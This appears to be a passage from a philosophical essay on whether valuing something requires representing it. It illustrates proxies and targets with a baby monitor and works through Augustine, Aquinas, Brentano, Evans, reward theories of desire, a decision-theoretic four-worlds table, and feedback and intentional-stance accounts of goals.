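# Whether valuing something requires representing it, and how proxies take the place of what is valued

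## What valuing, representing and using a proxy are

To value something is to care about it for its own sake, so that it guides one's choices and feelings. This includes wanting a thing as an end, caring about a person and loving someone. To represent something is to have a thought, image, word or other state that stands for it. Philosophers have long argued over whether an agent can value something it has no way to represent. A related problem is that the signs people use to keep track of what they value sometimes take its place.

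Suppose a parent is in the kitchen while their baby sleeps upstairs. The parent values the baby's wellbeing but hears only what comes through a baby monitor, which may be breathing, a cough, crying or silence. The baby's wellbeing is the *target*, the thing the parent values. A target can also be whatever a process is meant to bring about, as health is the target of a hospital. The sound is a *proxy*, something easier to detect or measure that the parent uses in place of the target. It is also a *signal*, which is a proxy that reaches the agent as an observation or an inner state. The relief the parent feels when the crying stops is a signal too. The baby's weight, written on a chart that nobody has opened for a month, is a proxy for the baby's health but not a signal, because nobody is observing it.

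On most nights, the difference between the child and the sound from the monitor doesn't matter. But if the battery dies, the monitor goes quiet and the parent relaxes, whether the child is asleep or ill. The parent could also produce the quiet on purpose by turning down the volume. Hardly any parent would count that as a success, but explaining why requires some philosophy.

### Accounts of valuing

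Philosophers disagree about what kind of state valuing is. Zhang surveys the main proposals in *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur*. For David Lewis, to value a thing is to desire to desire it. For Michael Smith, it is to judge the thing good. Many others take it to be a mixture of judgment, motivation and emotion. Rossi et al. reject all of these views, as well as the view that valuing is a single kind of feeling such as care. They hold that to value a thing is to have a sentiment towards it, and conclude that there are several ways of valuing, one for each type of sentiment.

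The best-known mixed account is Samuel Scheffler's. He sets four conditions for valuing something, which the parent in the kitchen easily meets. The parent believes the child's wellbeing is good, is prone to emotions about it (fear at a fever, relief when it breaks), experiences those emotions as appropriate, and treats facts about the child, such as a cry at two in the morning, as reasons to act.

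Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, thinks that valuing something doesn't require believing it valuable. His character Rafael regards professional sport as a waste of time, but gets caught up in the 2008 European football championship while living in Munich. He watches in pubs, learns about the German players, is frustrated when Spain score in the final, and feels no shame about any of this. He still says that following football is not a worthy pursuit. Kubala concludes that Rafael values football without believing it valuable. He points out that the only grounds for attributing to Rafael an implicit belief in football's worth would be the emotions and motives that the belief was supposed to explain. It is easier to accept that someone can believe a thing valuable without valuing it. Zhang describes a music lover who judges death metal to be good, largely on the word of others,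 and decides never to listen to it again because the headaches are not worth it.

Not much depends on this dispute when the topic is representation. Rafael has plenty of thoughts about football whether or not he thinks well of it. A different feature of these accounts matters far more, namely how much the agent must have in mind in order to want something at all. The theories of desire in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) differ sharply here:

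- The simplest action-based theory equates desiring some state of affairs with being disposed to act so as to bring it about. The definition contains no mention of belief or representation. It also implies that a woman with a tendency to stutter desires to stutter, which is why most of its friends have moved on to something more elaborate.
- The more elaborate version equates desire with a disposition to take whatever actions the agent *believes* are likely to bring the state of affairs about. A belief about what would help the child is partly about the child, so representation has come in with the repair.
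- Pleasure-based theories equate desire with a disposition to take pleasure in its *seeming* that the state of affairs holds, and displeasure in its seeming not to. A seeming is just what a baby monitor supplies.
- Timothy Schroeder's learning-based theory equates desire with using representations of the state of affairs to drive reward-based learning, the unconscious kind in which rewards shape later behaviour. On this theory a desire without a representation is impossible by definition.

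So a philosopher who picks a theory of desire for other reasons may already have partly settled whether valuing requires representing. The broad notion of valuing, which includes caring as well as desiring, leaves the question more open. Agnieszka Jaworska's account of caring is close to this notion. She holds that to care about someone is to be motivated to act for that person's welfare for its own sake, to feel good or bad at the prospect of the person doing well or badly, to attend to what affects the person, and to have the fears and reliefs that go with this.

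A person can want something both intrinsically (for its own sake) and instrumentally (for what it leads to). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a father who wants his child's welfare partly for the child's sake and partly because he would otherwise lose sleep. According to Kubala, people who value something purely instrumentally would give it up without a sense of loss if they could get its benefits some other way. A parent would happily exchange a monitor for a better one, but would not exchange their child in the same way.

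### Representation, content and error

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines mental representations as parts of a cognitive system that stand for, or are about, other things, often outside the system. A representation's *content* is what it is about, or how it presents the world as being. For example, the parent's thought that the baby is asleep has the content that the baby is asleep.

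A representation must also be able to get things wrong, and this is hard to explain. A causal link between a thing and a state of mind is not enough to make the state about that thing and nothing else. Suppose a state represented whatever caused it, a cruder theory than anyone has actually held. In the encyclopedia's example, a red wall in ordinary light and a white wall under a hidden red bulb produce the same state in an observer. That state would mean "this wall is either red or white and lit by a red bulb", and the observer would be right in both cases. Likewise, a sleeping baby and a dead monitor battery both lead the parent to think "asleep", so the thought would mean "asleep, or the battery is dead", and no parent would ever make a mistake.

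Philosophers distinguish the *distal* object, the thing out in the world (here the child), from the *proximal* one, the stimulation it causes at the senses (here the vibration at the parent's eardrum). Theorists widely agree that an adequate theory has to let representations be about distal things, but they disagree about what makes a representation about a distal thing. The most popular research programme, teleosemantics, appeals to biological function. Roughly, a state is about the child because of what the state, or the mechanism that uses it, is there to do.

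Proxies, similarly, are reliable only in some circumstances. The number of rings in a tree stump is a good guide to the tree's age if the tree grew in a normal climate, but a few severe droughts and fires may leave it with fewer rings than years. Dennis Stampe called the circumstances in which a sign can be trusted its fidelity conditions. For a baby monitor, these are that the battery is charged, the receiver is in range, and the baby cries when something is wrong. No improvement to the monitor can guarantee the last condition.

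The tree also helps distinguish proxies from representations. Many theorists hold that a representation must be *for* someone or something that uses it. A forester can use the rings, but nothing in the tree does, so by that standard the rings represent nothing to the tree itself. The monitor likewise makes a sound in the kitchen whether or not anyone is listening. The sound is a proxy because the parent uses it in place of the target. The parent's thought about the child is a representation, and the parent can still have it after throwing the monitor away.

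### Representing without observing

An agent can represent something it cannot currently observe, or could never observe. *The middle distance* (drossbucket, 2019), a blog essay, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith. An ordinary sunflower is directly coupled to the sun and turns as the sun moves, much as the metal strip in a thermostat curls as it heats. One could call the curl a representation of the temperature, but the physics fully explains the strip's behavior without that term. A hypothetical super-sunflower would keep trying to follow the sun even when the two were no longer in causal contact. Smith sees this disconnected tracking as the beginning of genuine aboutness.

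A parent at work with no monitor is in the super-sunflower's position, keeping a running idea of the child's afternoon without observing it. Even a parent standing over the cot doesn't observe the child's wellbeing directly, but infers it from the colour in the child's cheeks and the regular breathing. Parents also care about how their children will live after the parents have died, which no parent will observe. The claim that people can value only what they can observe is therefore much stronger than the claim that they can value only what they can represent, and it needs separate support.

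### When a desire is satisfied

Beliefs and desires both have content, but they differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true when things are as the believer takes them to be, while a desire is satisfied when things turn out as the person wanted. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Introduction*, explain the metaphor: when a belief doesn't match the world, the belief should change, but when a desire doesn't match the world, the world should change.

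The *satisfaction condition* of a desire is the state of the world that would fulfil it, whether or not the agent ever learns of it. This condition can be hard to specify. If Nora wants tea, she presumably wants to drink a cup fairly soon, not merely to own one or to drink one some day, and she may still object if the tea is stale or poisoned. The condition for a parent's desire for their child's wellbeing is vaguer still, but there are clear cases, such as a high fever, in which the desire is unfulfilled.

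People also speak of satisfying a desire when they mean that it has gone away in the normal way, as hunger does after a meal. Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, distinguishes this sense from the one in which the world is as desired. A pill that erased the desire to eat would end the desire without satisfying it in either sense. An insatiable eater wants to eat and is eating, so the world is as desired, but the desire does not subside. We also can't tell what a desire was for by noting what ended it. Shaw quotes Wittgenstein's joke against Bertrand Russell that if someone wanted an apple and a punch in the stomach took the appetite away, then the punch must have been what the person originally wanted.

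Feeling satisfied is different from having a desire satisfied. Consider a parent who wants their child to be well and listens through a baby monitor. If the child is sleeping soundly but the monitor crackles with interference, the parent is miserable even though the desire is satisfied. If the child is feverish but the monitor's battery is dead, the parent feels fine even though the desire is not satisfied. Turning down the volume doesn't help satisfy the desire, because it changes the signal and the feeling but not what must be true for the desire to be satisfied.

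### Three questions that people run together

We cannot tell whether valuing requires a representation just by observing that an agent reliably gets what it is after, because some skilled behaviour may not rely on representations. A fielder might catch a ball by calculating where it will land, or by running so that the ball appears to move at a constant velocity. On the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's account, the second strategy does not meaningfully rely on computations or representations. If a fielder can catch a ball this way, perhaps agents can achieve some goals without representations too.

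People who are sure that valuing involves representation still have to work out what a given state is about. Rafael, for example, may never have valued football, only the buzz of the tournament. Kubala suggests watching what he does when the tournament is over. If he still follows matches and still minds who wins, he probably valued football. The same doubt applies to the parent, who might care about the child or only about peace and quiet. The fact that only sound reaches the parent does not show that the parent values sound, because how the parent learns about the child is different from what the parent cares about.

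Suppose the family hires a night nurse and pays a bonus for every hour in which the monitor records no crying. The bonus is a form of optimisation, meaning any process that selects, rewards or searches for more of some quantity. Quiet hours, the proxy, may well increase while the child does no better, or does worse, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Yet the nurse may fully understand the child's wellbeing, and the parents may value nothing else. So a growing gap between proxy and target does not by itself show what anyone involved valued or could represent.

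Philosophers have taken roughly four positions on whether an agent can value something it has no way to represent. Some hold that nobody can value a thing without representing it, a view that goes back at least to Augustine. Others hold that an agent can have a goal that nothing inside it represents, because something else, such as its function or its pattern of behaviour, can determine what the goal is. A third group holds that valuing requires a representation, but that a name or a description that picks out the thing is enough, even for someone who knows almost nothing else about it. Others, including psychological hedonists, hold that agents only ever value the inner signal, which in the kitchen example would be the parent's own relief and not the child upstairs.

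## The case that nothing can be valued unless it is represented

The oldest of these positions is that nothing can be valued unless it is represented. If someone claims to love a thing but cannot describe, picture or recognise it, we naturally ask what they love. Yet people often seem to value things without representing them. Students long to know subjects they have not studied, and expectant parents love a child they have never met.

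### Loving what one does not know

Augustine, in *On the Trinity*, takes it as settled that no one can love something he knows nothing about. He then looks for counterexamples among students, who want something they do not yet have, and finds that most of them already know something about what they want. Nobody would take up rhetoric without knowing that it is the science of speaking. People who love a good man they have never met know what virtue is. Someone who cannot read may long to learn after watching one person send written words to another far away, but he has then already seen the result he wants.

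The hard case for this view is a man who hears the word *temetum* and wants to know what it means. He seems to love exactly the thing he lacks. He can't be after the sound of the word or the fact that it is a sign of something, because he already knows both. Augustine answers that the man loves something more general that he does know, which is how good it is to understand what other people say. If asked why he cares about *temetum*, he will reply that he might hear it or read it and not understand. Augustine adds that the man may lose interest when he learns that *temetum* is an old word for wine that nobody uses any more. If he doesn't care about the old books either, he may decide that the word isn't worth remembering. Losing interest so easily is some evidence that he never loved the word itself.

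Augustine also considers people who imagine an unknown thing by combining things they have known, and who love it as they imagine it. If the real thing turns out to be different, they may not love it, and if they do, their love begins only then. If it matches, they can truly say that they loved it all along. Expectant parents are a difficult case for this view. If they imagined a calm baby and had an irritable one, most would say that they had loved this child from the start and had been wrong about her temperament. Augustine can agree, since they also knew in a general way that a child was coming. But then his rule establishes only that they loved something they knew, not whether it was the child or their picture of her.

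The rule is also suspiciously easy to defend. However ignorant the lover, a defender can always find something he does know and call that the real object of his love. Augustine does this even for the person who wants to know unknown things for no further reason. He says that this person knows what knowing is and loves it, so he loves *to know* unknown things without loving the things themselves. If every case can be explained this way, no case can refute the rule, and the cases that fit it give it little support.

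The substitute object also looks forced in the *temetum* example. The man wants the meaning of this word, and telling him the meaning of another one won't do. A simpler reply keeps the meaning of *temetum* as the object of his desire. His desire is satisfied if he comes to know what the word means, and he can represent that condition without knowing the answer.

### Seeking what one does not know

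The same reply deals with a much older puzzle from Plato's dialogue *Meno*, in which Meno asks Socrates how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is. The puzzle is that people who know the thing have no need to look for it, and people who don't know it will not recognise it when they find it. Since people do inquire, a critic of Augustine can argue that inquirers want things they do not know, so wanting cannot require knowing.

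The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas considers a version of this objection in *Whether knowledge is a cause of love?*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*. To have a science is to know it, so people who knew a science would already have it and would not seek it. But people do seek the sciences, so they must seek things they don't know.

Aquinas replies that knowing comes in degrees. People who seek a science know it in a general way, through one of its effects, or because they have heard others praise it, but they know it perfectly only when they have it. A student can want to learn rhetoric because he knows it enables people to persuade others, even if he can't persuade anyone himself. Similarly, the man who asks about *temetum* can think of wine, oil and bread as possible answers, and he knows what sort of dictionary entry would settle the matter. He doesn't know which answer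 is correct, but having the possibilities in mind is enough for him to want the answer and to recognise it.

This works only for people who have some question to start from. Someone who has never come across or heard of writing cannot want to learn to read. Defenders of the representation requirement accept this, and seem right to. Such a person might be restless, but nothing would make the restlessness a desire to read rather than a desire for a walk.

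### Why a good that nobody has in mind moves nobody

Besides explaining away counterexamples, Aquinas gives a reason to believe the rule. He holds that the good is both the cause and the object of love, but that it moves the appetite only when apprehended, meaning that the agent has perceived it or thought of it. So love requires some apprehension of the thing loved.

The argument can also be made in less scholastic terms. Suppose a parent gets up at two in the morning so that the baby will be warm. The baby's being warm at five past two can't be what gets the parent out of bed, because it hasn't happened yet, but a thought of it can. If valuing is to guide choice towards things that are absent or in the future, something in the agent now has to do the guiding.

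This argument is persuasive about deliberate action but less so about valuing in general, because a habit or a reflex can also guide behaviour, and it is not clear that a habit represents anything. Aquinas himself grants that things without minds have a natural love, and he attributes the knowledge behind it to their creator.

Aquinas also considers the objection that people in this life can love God in himself but cannot know God in himself, so their love exceeds their knowledge. He replies that love and knowledge have different standards of perfection. To know a thing perfectly, one must distinguish everything in it, including its parts, powers and properties. Love is directed at the thing as a whole, so it can be complete when the knowledge is not. The parents of a day-old baby know almost nothing about her, but nobody thinks they must therefore love her only slightly. On Aquinas's view,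 then, one must know a thing to love it, but the strength of the love does not depend on how much one knows.

In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), the philosopher Franz Brentano made the requirement a claim about how minds are built. Kriegel, in *Brentano's Classification of Mental Phenomena*, explains that Brentano recognised three basic kinds of mental state. In a *presentation*, something appears to a person, as when they entertain an idea. In a *judgement*, the person takes something to be true or false. In the third kind, which Brentano called interest or love and hate, the person takes something to be good or bad. This kind includes emotion, will, pleasure and pain. Every judgement and every state of interest is also a presentation, but some presentations are neither. To want a beer, for example, is to have beer presented to one as good, which requires having it presented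 at all.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brentano's Theory of Judgement* illustrates the point about judgement with the example of someone who wonders whether there is life beyond the earth and eventually decides. The person must have the idea of extraterrestrial life before they can accept or reject it. By the same reasoning, someone who hopes for extraterrestrial life must have in mind the same thing that believers accept and sceptics deny.

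Brentano's version covers cases that the example of the parent getting out of bed does not. According to Kriegel, Brentano counted even wishes for unattainable things, such as immortality, as states of interest. These wishes may never guide a choice, but they are still wishes *for* something.

A standard objection to Brentano's claim that all mental states have objects is that some, such as a sad mood, do not appear to be about anything, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano (1838-1917)* notes. This does little harm to the narrower claim about valuing, because people who value always value something. A more serious worry is that Brentano relied mainly on people's awareness of their own experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano* reports that he denied the existence of unconscious mental acts. His scheme therefore has no place for goals that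 people are entirely unaware of, but it offers little argument against the view that such goals exist.

### Thinking of one thing in particular

Parents love their particular baby, and if they lost it, a similar one would not console them. So anyone who claims that valuing requires representing has to explain what it takes to represent one particular thing.

Gareth Evans, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), defended Russell's Principle, the principle that people can think about an object only if they can distinguish it from all other things. Grush (2018), in *Understanding Evans*, lists three ways of doing so: perceiving the object and working out where it is, being able to recognise it, or knowing something that is true of it alone. Evans was arguing against what he called the Photograph Model, on which a thought is about whatever caused it, just as a photograph shows one twin and not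 the other solely because that twin was in front of the camera. He agreed that a causal link is often necessary but denied that it is ever sufficient.

Evans was writing about thought, but his point extends easily to desire, because to want a particular person to be happy, one has to think of that person. Sainsbury (2025), in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, discusses an example of Evans's in which a blindfolded speaker points towards a group of people and says something about "that person". Evans suggests that the words may refer to whoever is in line with the finger, even though the speaker is not thinking of anyone in particular. Suppose the speaker says "I hope that person gets home safely". It would be odd to say that he has come to care about the woman he happens to be pointing at, since he would have said the same words with the same feeling if she had swapped places with her neighbour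 a moment earlier.

But Evans required a great deal. He held that thought about a material object ultimately rests on an idea of it as a thing of a certain kind at a certain place and time, and that any other way of thinking about the object has to connect with such an idea. Sainsbury objects that he can think about a book's author while reading it without knowing of any place where the author has ever been. He could presumably wish the author well, too. He considers a milder requirement, that thinkers need only know what it *would be* for the author to be the person at some place and time. But he argues that they could hardly know that without already being able to think about the author.

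Grush defends Evans against a related criticism, that people can think about someone merely by using a name. Grush argues that this confuses what a word refers to with what its user can think about. For valuing, it is enough that the blindfold case supports a much weaker principle than Evans's. The speaker is connected to the woman only by being pointed at her, so the case doesn't show that a devoted reader must be able to locate an author in space.

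### Desire and the reward system

Timothy Schroeder reached the representation requirement from neuroscience, through the learning-based theory of desire in his *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the theory holds that some brain regions represent objects in the outside world, and others represent bodily conditions such as blood sugar. These representations send signals to dopamine cells in the midbrain, which then broadcast a general reward signal. The reward signal helps to select the current action and, over time, forms habits and new desires. A representation is an intrinsic desire if it can keep driving the reward signal without continued help from its associations with other things.

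Suppose a parent's brain also represents the baby, and this representation feeds the reward signal. It may do so only because a healthy baby has usually meant a full night's sleep. In that case, its effect on the reward signal should fade if the baby stays healthy but the parent stops sleeping through the night, and the parent never desired the baby's health for its own sake. If the effect persists through months of broken nights, the desire is intrinsic.

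Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder developed the theory in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). *Desire's Own Reasons*, a paper on whether there can be reasons for wanting things, summarises their view as the claim that people desire something when their reward system makes it count as a reward. A Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book points out that, on this view, neither an urge to act nor a feeling of pleasure is essential to desire. In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) proposes that desiring something consists in the reward system predicting that it will be rewarding, rather than treating it as a reward when it arrives. This changes the timing, but desire still requires a representation.

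The theory does not settle the matter, partly because most philosophers don't hold it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the action-based theory the most widely held account of desire. The neuroscience also doesn't fit the theory neatly. The reviewer of Schroeder's first book notes that dopamine signals also reflect novelty and uncertainty, and that 14 percent of midbrain dopamine neurons fire in response to aversive stimuli such as pain.

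The same reviewer objects with the case of a hungry child who reaches for a bread roll. Schroeder holds that desires for food are only instrumental. On this view, the child intrinsically desires that the body stay close to certain set points, such as a normal blood sugar level, which the hypothalamus represents. The reviewer thinks it is a stretch to say that this is all the child wants for its own sake.

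The example also shows that Schroeder and Augustine defend slightly different claims. The child has never heard of blood sugar, so Augustine would say that it is wholly unknown to the child, who therefore cannot love it. Schroeder would say that the child desires it because a cluster of cells represents it. Some philosophers who say that agents must represent what they value mean that the agent must be able to think of the thing. Others mean only that some part of the agent must represent it, and the reward theory supports only this weaker claim.

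### Four possible nights

Decision theory offers a version of the argument that doesn't depend on any view about the brain. Decision theorists describe an agent's preferences with a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The outcomes are the possibilities that the agent distinguishes. They form a *partition*, a division of all the ways the world might be into cells that don't overlap and leave nothing out. Two worlds in the same cell get the same utility, because the agent treats them as a single outcome and the function assigns each outcome only one number.

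In the baby monitor example, suppose that only two things can vary, whether the child is well and whether the monitor is quiet. There are then four possible nights, and the parent distinguishes all of them. Suppose the family also has a parrot that hears the monitor but has no concept of how the child is. The parrot distinguishes only quiet nights, with some utility *x*, and noisy nights, with some utility *y*.

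| World | Child | Monitor | Parent's utility | Parrot's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | well | quiet | 10 | *x* |
| B | well | noisy | 9 | *y* |
| C | unwell | quiet | 0 | *x* |
| D | unwell | noisy | 3 | *y* |

The parent much prefers A to C. The parrot cannot have this preference, whatever *x* and *y* are, because A and C are the same outcome to it. It has no view on the matter, which is different from the indifference of a callous lodger who understands that the child is ill and doesn't mind.

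There are 75 ways to rank four worlds if ties are allowed. The parent could have any of these rankings, but the parrot can have only three, because it can only prefer quiet, prefer noise or not care which. It also can't combine some preferences that it could copy individually. The parent wants the monitor to be quiet if the child is well, and so ranks A above B, but wants it to make noise if the child is unwell, and so ranks D above C. The parrot can copy the first preference only if *x* is greater than *y*, and the second only if *y* is greater than *x*.

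The difference also affects behaviour. Suppose the monitor is noisy and somebody could turn the volume down. If the child is well, this moves the parent from B to A, a gain of 1. If the child is unwell, it moves the parent from D to C, a loss of 3. Let *p* be the parent's probability that the child is unwell. The expected gain is (1 − *p*) − 3*p*, or 1 − 4*p*, so the parent should turn the volume down only if *p* is below one quarter. For the parrot the gain is always *x* − *y*. No news about the child could change it, because neither the parrot's beliefs nor its preferences distinguish a well child from an unwell one.

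The parent can prefer A to C without being able to observe which is actual. The child's health is a latent variable, which the parent has to infer because they cannot observe it, and one can have preferences about such a variable as long as one can think about it.

An opponent can reject the argument's premise that utilities attach to the possibilities the agent itself distinguishes. Suppose the parrot habitually squawked until somebody went upstairs, but only on nights when the child was ill. An observer might then find that a utility function over all four worlds predicts the parrot's behaviour well. The two sides disagree about whether that function would describe the parrot's own values or only be a convenient summary for the observer. The partition argument does not settle this, because it assumes that preferences are states of the agent's own mind.

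### Divisions that carry values

In the four-worlds example, the agent first partitions the possible worlds and then assigns values to the parts. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that, for human beings, partitioning and valuing cannot be separated this clearly.

Aronowitz first distinguishes the concepts people have from the divisions they use. Someone who lacks the concept of jai alai, a ball game, cannot ask whether to play it tomorrow, but most people who have the concept never ask either. When they plan a day, they divide their options in a particular way, such as into working or relaxing, or into staying in or going out. She calls the set of states and options a person uses to make a decision a *state space*.

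Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha now rejects the rule that separates meat from dairy, and her feelings and speech fit her secular life. Yet when she thinks about lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, rather than, say, whether to have something spicy. Asking that question sometimes leads her to choose a different meal than she otherwise would. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent and still partly values what she has disavowed.

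A designer might want an artificial agent to escape from hedge mazes quickly. The designer first sets the reward, then works out which simplified map of the mazes would serve best for the least computation. The map reflects the agent's values but adds nothing to them, since anyone who knew the reward, the mazes and the agent's limits could work it out. Aronowitz argues that human state spaces do not derive from people's current rewards in this way, because language, culture and personal history also shape them. In one experiment she cites, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it when the direction of motion changed, which is also where French tends to use a new verb. Since such divisions have sources other than reward and affect what people choose, she counts them as part of valuing.

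She also describes Hamza, who values birds and always picks the best option for them among those he considers. When he buys windows, he divides them into single-pane and double-pane, although he knows that a visible coating matters much more to birds, so he ends up with windows worse for birds than others he could have bought. The usual view is that Hamza fully values birds but has reasoned badly about windows. Aronowitz thinks that if he keeps doing this, part of him does not value birds.

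The evidence for this is weaker than the argument needs. The French and German experiment indicates that people's divisions depend on more than their current rewards, but not that the divisions are values. Aronowitz says that she could not identify any empirical tests of the specific claim that past values survive in the way people divide up the present. A sceptic could say that Masha's question is just a habit left behind by a value, as when people who have moved house still reach for a light switch that is no longer there. Aronowitz also restricts her conclusion to agents with limited computing power. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, for instance, regrouping the possibilities never changes how desirable an act is, because the desirability of a coarse possibility is the average desirability of the finer ones inside it, weighted by their probabilities.

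Jeffrey's result does not extend to the parrot, however, because the parrot has no finer possibilities to average over. Suppose the parent values the child being well at 10 and unwell at 0, and thinks a quiet monitor means a 90 percent chance that the child is well. A quiet night is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0, or 9. The parent can think simply in terms of quiet nights and lose nothing, but only because that 9 is an average of the values the parent gives to the two possibilities.

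Aronowitz starts from models of reward-based learning in which reward is just a number that arrives at a certain time and does not represent what it is a reward for. On the simplest theory of this kind, people value a sister if reward arrives when they are in situations linked to the sister's existence or wellbeing. The environment connects the reward to the sister, and no thought about her is needed. This theory is about as favorable as any to the view that valuing does not require representation. If Aronowitz is right, even this theory leaves out part of what people value until one adds how they represent their options.

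### How much has to be represented

Apart from Evans's principle, these arguments require people to know very little about what they value. Augustine's students know what they love only "generically". Aquinas allows that people can love a science because they have heard it praised. In the four-worlds example, the parent needs only to distinguish the nights when the child is well from the nights when she isn't, which takes no knowledge of medicine. A crude concept is enough to start with, though a richer one allows for more preferences because it divides the possibilities more finely.

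A crude concept can support a preference that covers things the person has no specific concept of. A parent in 1800 had no concept of a vitamin, and so could not have wanted the child to have enough vitamin D, under that description. But the parent could think that something might be wrong with the child that no doctor understood, and could want the child to be free of it, whatever it was. If the child was short of vitamin D, that wish covered the deficiency.

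Counting such vague thoughts as representations makes the requirement easier to accept but less interesting. People who can think of "whatever is wrong with her" can care about many things they have no specific idea of, so it is hard to find anything they cannot value for lack of a representation. The requirement rules out much more for the parrot, which cannot form even a vague thought about how the child is.

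## The case that a goal does not need a representation in the agent

Engineers and biologists routinely attribute goals to things that have no thoughts. A torpedo homes in on a ship, a salmon swims back to the stream where it hatched, and a tadpole grows into a frog. If these are real goals, then something other than an agent's thoughts, such as its pattern of behaviour or the history that produced it, can determine its goals. Even the parrot, which cannot think about how the child is, might then have the child's recovery as a goal.

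### Purpose as feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, set out to identify purposes by looking at what affects an object and how the object affects its surroundings, ignoring its internal structure. They call behaviour purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal, which they define as a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism qualifies, but a clock doesn't, even though someone made it for a purpose, because its hands don't move toward any final condition.

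Negative feedback guides a homing torpedo. Signals from the goal reach the torpedo, and the remaining error controls what it does next. Suppose a torpedo has a microphone on each side and a rudder that turns it towards the louder sound. If a ship is off to the left, the left microphone picks up more noise and the torpedo turns left until the two sides match. If the ship moves, the mismatch returns and the rudder corrects again. The torpedo can follow a ship around a bay without containing a chart or a picture of the ship.

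The account also explains one kind of failure. A machine that chases a light and corrects too strongly will overshoot, correct even more strongly the other way, and swing wider and wider until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this with patients with a disease of the cerebellum. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more widely the closer it gets to the mouth, and the water spills.

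Feedback alone cannot define a goal, however. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that a salmon may be heading for a stream that has dried up. The stream sends no signals, but the salmon still seems to have the goal of reaching it. The philosopher Ernest Nagel looked instead for behaviour that reaches the same end from many starting points and stays on course when something interferes. But a marble in a bowl meets both conditions, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the side and rolls back if someone nudges it. Nagel added a condition to exclude the marble, but Okasha finds it obscure. He thinks nobody has produced a version of this account that excludes such cases, picks out a single goal and allows the goal to be something that doesn't exist.

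Some feedback devices may contain a representation of their goal. A thermostat has a dial that someone sets to 20 degrees, and it switches the boiler on when the room is colder than that. Okasha notes that one way to produce goal-directed behaviour is to compare an inner state that represents the goal with the actual state, and then change the actual state. If the dial setting counts as such an inner state, the thermostat is a poor example of a goal without a representation. The torpedo is a better example, because nothing in it corresponds to the dial.

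### Preference as a pattern of choice

In economics, the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938, avoids questions about what goes on inside an agent. An agent who takes one option when another is available reveals a preference for the first. The choices must be consistent, so someone who takes tea when coffee is available must not take coffee on another occasion when tea is available. If an agent's choices from every possible menu are consistent in this way, the options can be ranked so that the agent always takes the highest-ranked one available. Some economists treat the choices only as evidence of preferences. On a stricter reading, preferring is nothing more than choosing in this pattern, so it requires no representation.

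On the strict reading, a parrot that squawked until somebody went upstairs, but only when the child was ill, would prefer that somebody attend to a sick child. But choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. The parent in the four-nights example turns down a noisy monitor if they think there is only a 10 percent chance that the child is unwell, and so does a lodger who wants only quiet. At 50 percent, the parent would leave the monitor on and the lodger would not. An observer can use this difference only by knowing what the parent believes about the child, so the strict reading still depends on the parent having a representation, in the form of a belief.

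### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett accepts that beliefs and desires have to come together, and treats both as part of an interpretation. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. One can use physics, or one can assume that it will do what it was designed to do, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. The third way is to adopt the *intentional stance*, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively really does have beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them.

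Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them reliably predicts its behaviour, which seems to count far too many things as having goals. He gives the example of the lectern in his lecture room. If we suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. He replies that the lectern doesn't qualify because everyone already knew it would stay put and invented the beliefs and desires to fit. With a chess computer, by contrast, asking what a good player would want to do is often the only practical way to predict the next move.

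A harder worry is that goals would then depend on the observer. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they foresee each movement of his fingers as he dials. But they miss a real pattern if they don't also see that countless other movements, or a call from someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective matter.

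Dennett allows that agents have representations, but he reverses the usual order of explanation. First we find that we can predict something's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, and then we interpret some of its inner states as representations because of how they help regulate that behaviour. He expects brains to contain something like a language, but regards this as a separate empirical claim.

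Jonathan Bennett would restrict the strategy further. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he argues that talk of wanting is justified when it unifies behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many stimuli. The common factor is that it wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A thermostat seems to fail this test, since one simple mechanism explains everything it does. Bennett's condition sensibly excludes the lectern and the thermostat, but it also excludes the torpedo.

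### Goals from biological function

Biologists often look to an organism's past rather than its behaviour. Ernst Mayr called a process *teleonomic* if an evolved program guides it towards an endpoint. Okasha explains that this avoids the puzzle of how a future outcome can cause a present action, because the program exists before the process begins. Mayr thought feedback only makes such processes more precise. But he also held that the program encodes the goal, which sounds much like a representation in the genes. Okasha doubts that such a program exists, since genes respond to their surroundings and are not a fixed set of instructions.

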